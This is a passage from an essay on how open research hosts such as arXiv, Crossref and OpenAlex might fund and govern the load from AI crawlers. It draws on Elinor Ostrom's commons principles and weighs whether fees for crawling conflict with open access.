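Pooled funding avoids the trouble of billing, but each contributor is better off if the others pay. arXiv asks those who profit from its papers to consider becoming sponsors, but sponsorship is "completely optional". If ten AI companies depend on arXiv, they could easily afford to cover its deficit, but each can reasonably hope that the other nine will do so.

Governments could fund this capacity through public grants or a levy. Many European countries already charge a levy on copying devices or blank media and pass the money to authors and other rights holders. If AI companies had a combined annual revenue of $20 billion, for example, a levy of 0.01% of that revenue would raise $2 million a year, about as much as Crossref's cloud bill.

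Dividing the money among hosts is harder. A fund that paid hosts for each bot request they received would reward them for leaving their sites open to wasteful crawling. Paying part of a host's audited running costs would avoid this, though it might favour large hosts that can afford an audit. A levy on revenue would give the companies no reason to send fewer requests, so the fund would also need to set quotas.

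Groups have managed to share a limited resource before, without selling it or handing it to the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had looked after for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
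- The rules fit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups that govern themselves.

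In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule limited the size of the herd, and neighbours could see whether someone was breaking it.

Crossref comes fairly close on rule-making. Each member has one vote in board elections, whether it pays $200 or $50,000 a year, and a committee of members recommends the fees. But API users who aren't members have no vote, and they include many of the developers whose agents cause the load. At OpenAlex, a paid plan includes the right to nominate people to the advisory board. A fund for research services would need seats for hosts, AI companies and small users, and it would be wise not to give votes in proportion to payments, because the heaviest users could then set their own quotas.

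Monitoring is much harder here than in Törbel. On many irrigation systems, the farmer waiting for the next turn watches the one who has the water now. Users of a website can't see each other's requests, and an AI company that counted its own requests would have an incentive to underreport them. Hosts could publish monthly totals for each operator that signs its requests, and an independent auditor could compare those totals with the operator's records. An operator that exceeded its quota might first get slower service, then pay a higher fee, and lose access only if it kept exceeding the quota.

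Open websites are least able to meet the first of Ostrom's conditions. Villagers know who lives among them and would notice a stranger's cow, but an operator whose crawler uses thousands of home internet connections can stay anonymous. Such an operator belongs to no group, pays no levy and has no reputation to lose. Shared rules can therefore work among operators that identify themselves, but hosts would still have to defend themselves against the rest. Hosts would also have to cooperate with each other, since few AI companies would negotiate separately with thousands of repositories. An organisation like COAR could agree on general terms for its members, and each repository could set limits to suit its own servers.

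### Do fees betray open access?

The Budapest definition of open access includes the right to crawl articles, so charging a fee for crawling looks like a clear breach. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) criticises Cloudflare's marketplace more broadly, as part of a trend towards "data enclosure", in which owners restrict access to material that AI developers could previously collect. Fees could strengthen the largest AI companies, which can pay for everything, at the expense of students and small laboratories.

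Supporters of fees can reply that free access has already failed some of the people it was meant to serve. Students at the University of North Carolina could not use their catalogue while crawlers were searching it, and the Environmental Data Initiative now requires a login for its API. The Budapest FAQ also accepts that someone other than the reader has to pay.

This is a good argument for charging enough to cover the cost of load, but not for charging whatever the papers are worth. If a thousand requests cost a host eight cents, the load doesn't justify a price of $10. The collection should also remain available to people who pay nothing, even if they have to wait longer.

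OpenAlex largely passes this test. It says, "We sell services, not data", and anyone may copy and republish the data. Getting all nine million works from Japan through its API costs about $9. Someone who can't pay could collect them in nine days with the free allowance, or download the monthly copy. These options are slower or less current, which matters little to someone writing a history of Japanese chemistry but more to a laboratory tracking an epidemic. OpenAlex could waive the fee in such cases, as Crossref does with membership for organisations in certain countries.

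In the longer term, a host that sells fast access might let free access get worse. Wikimedia's 30% cap limits how much it can depend on such sales. OpenAlex's safeguard is that its code and data are open, so another organisation could start a competing service. Hosts could also publish each year what a thousand requests cost them, so users could see whether the fees still matched that cost.
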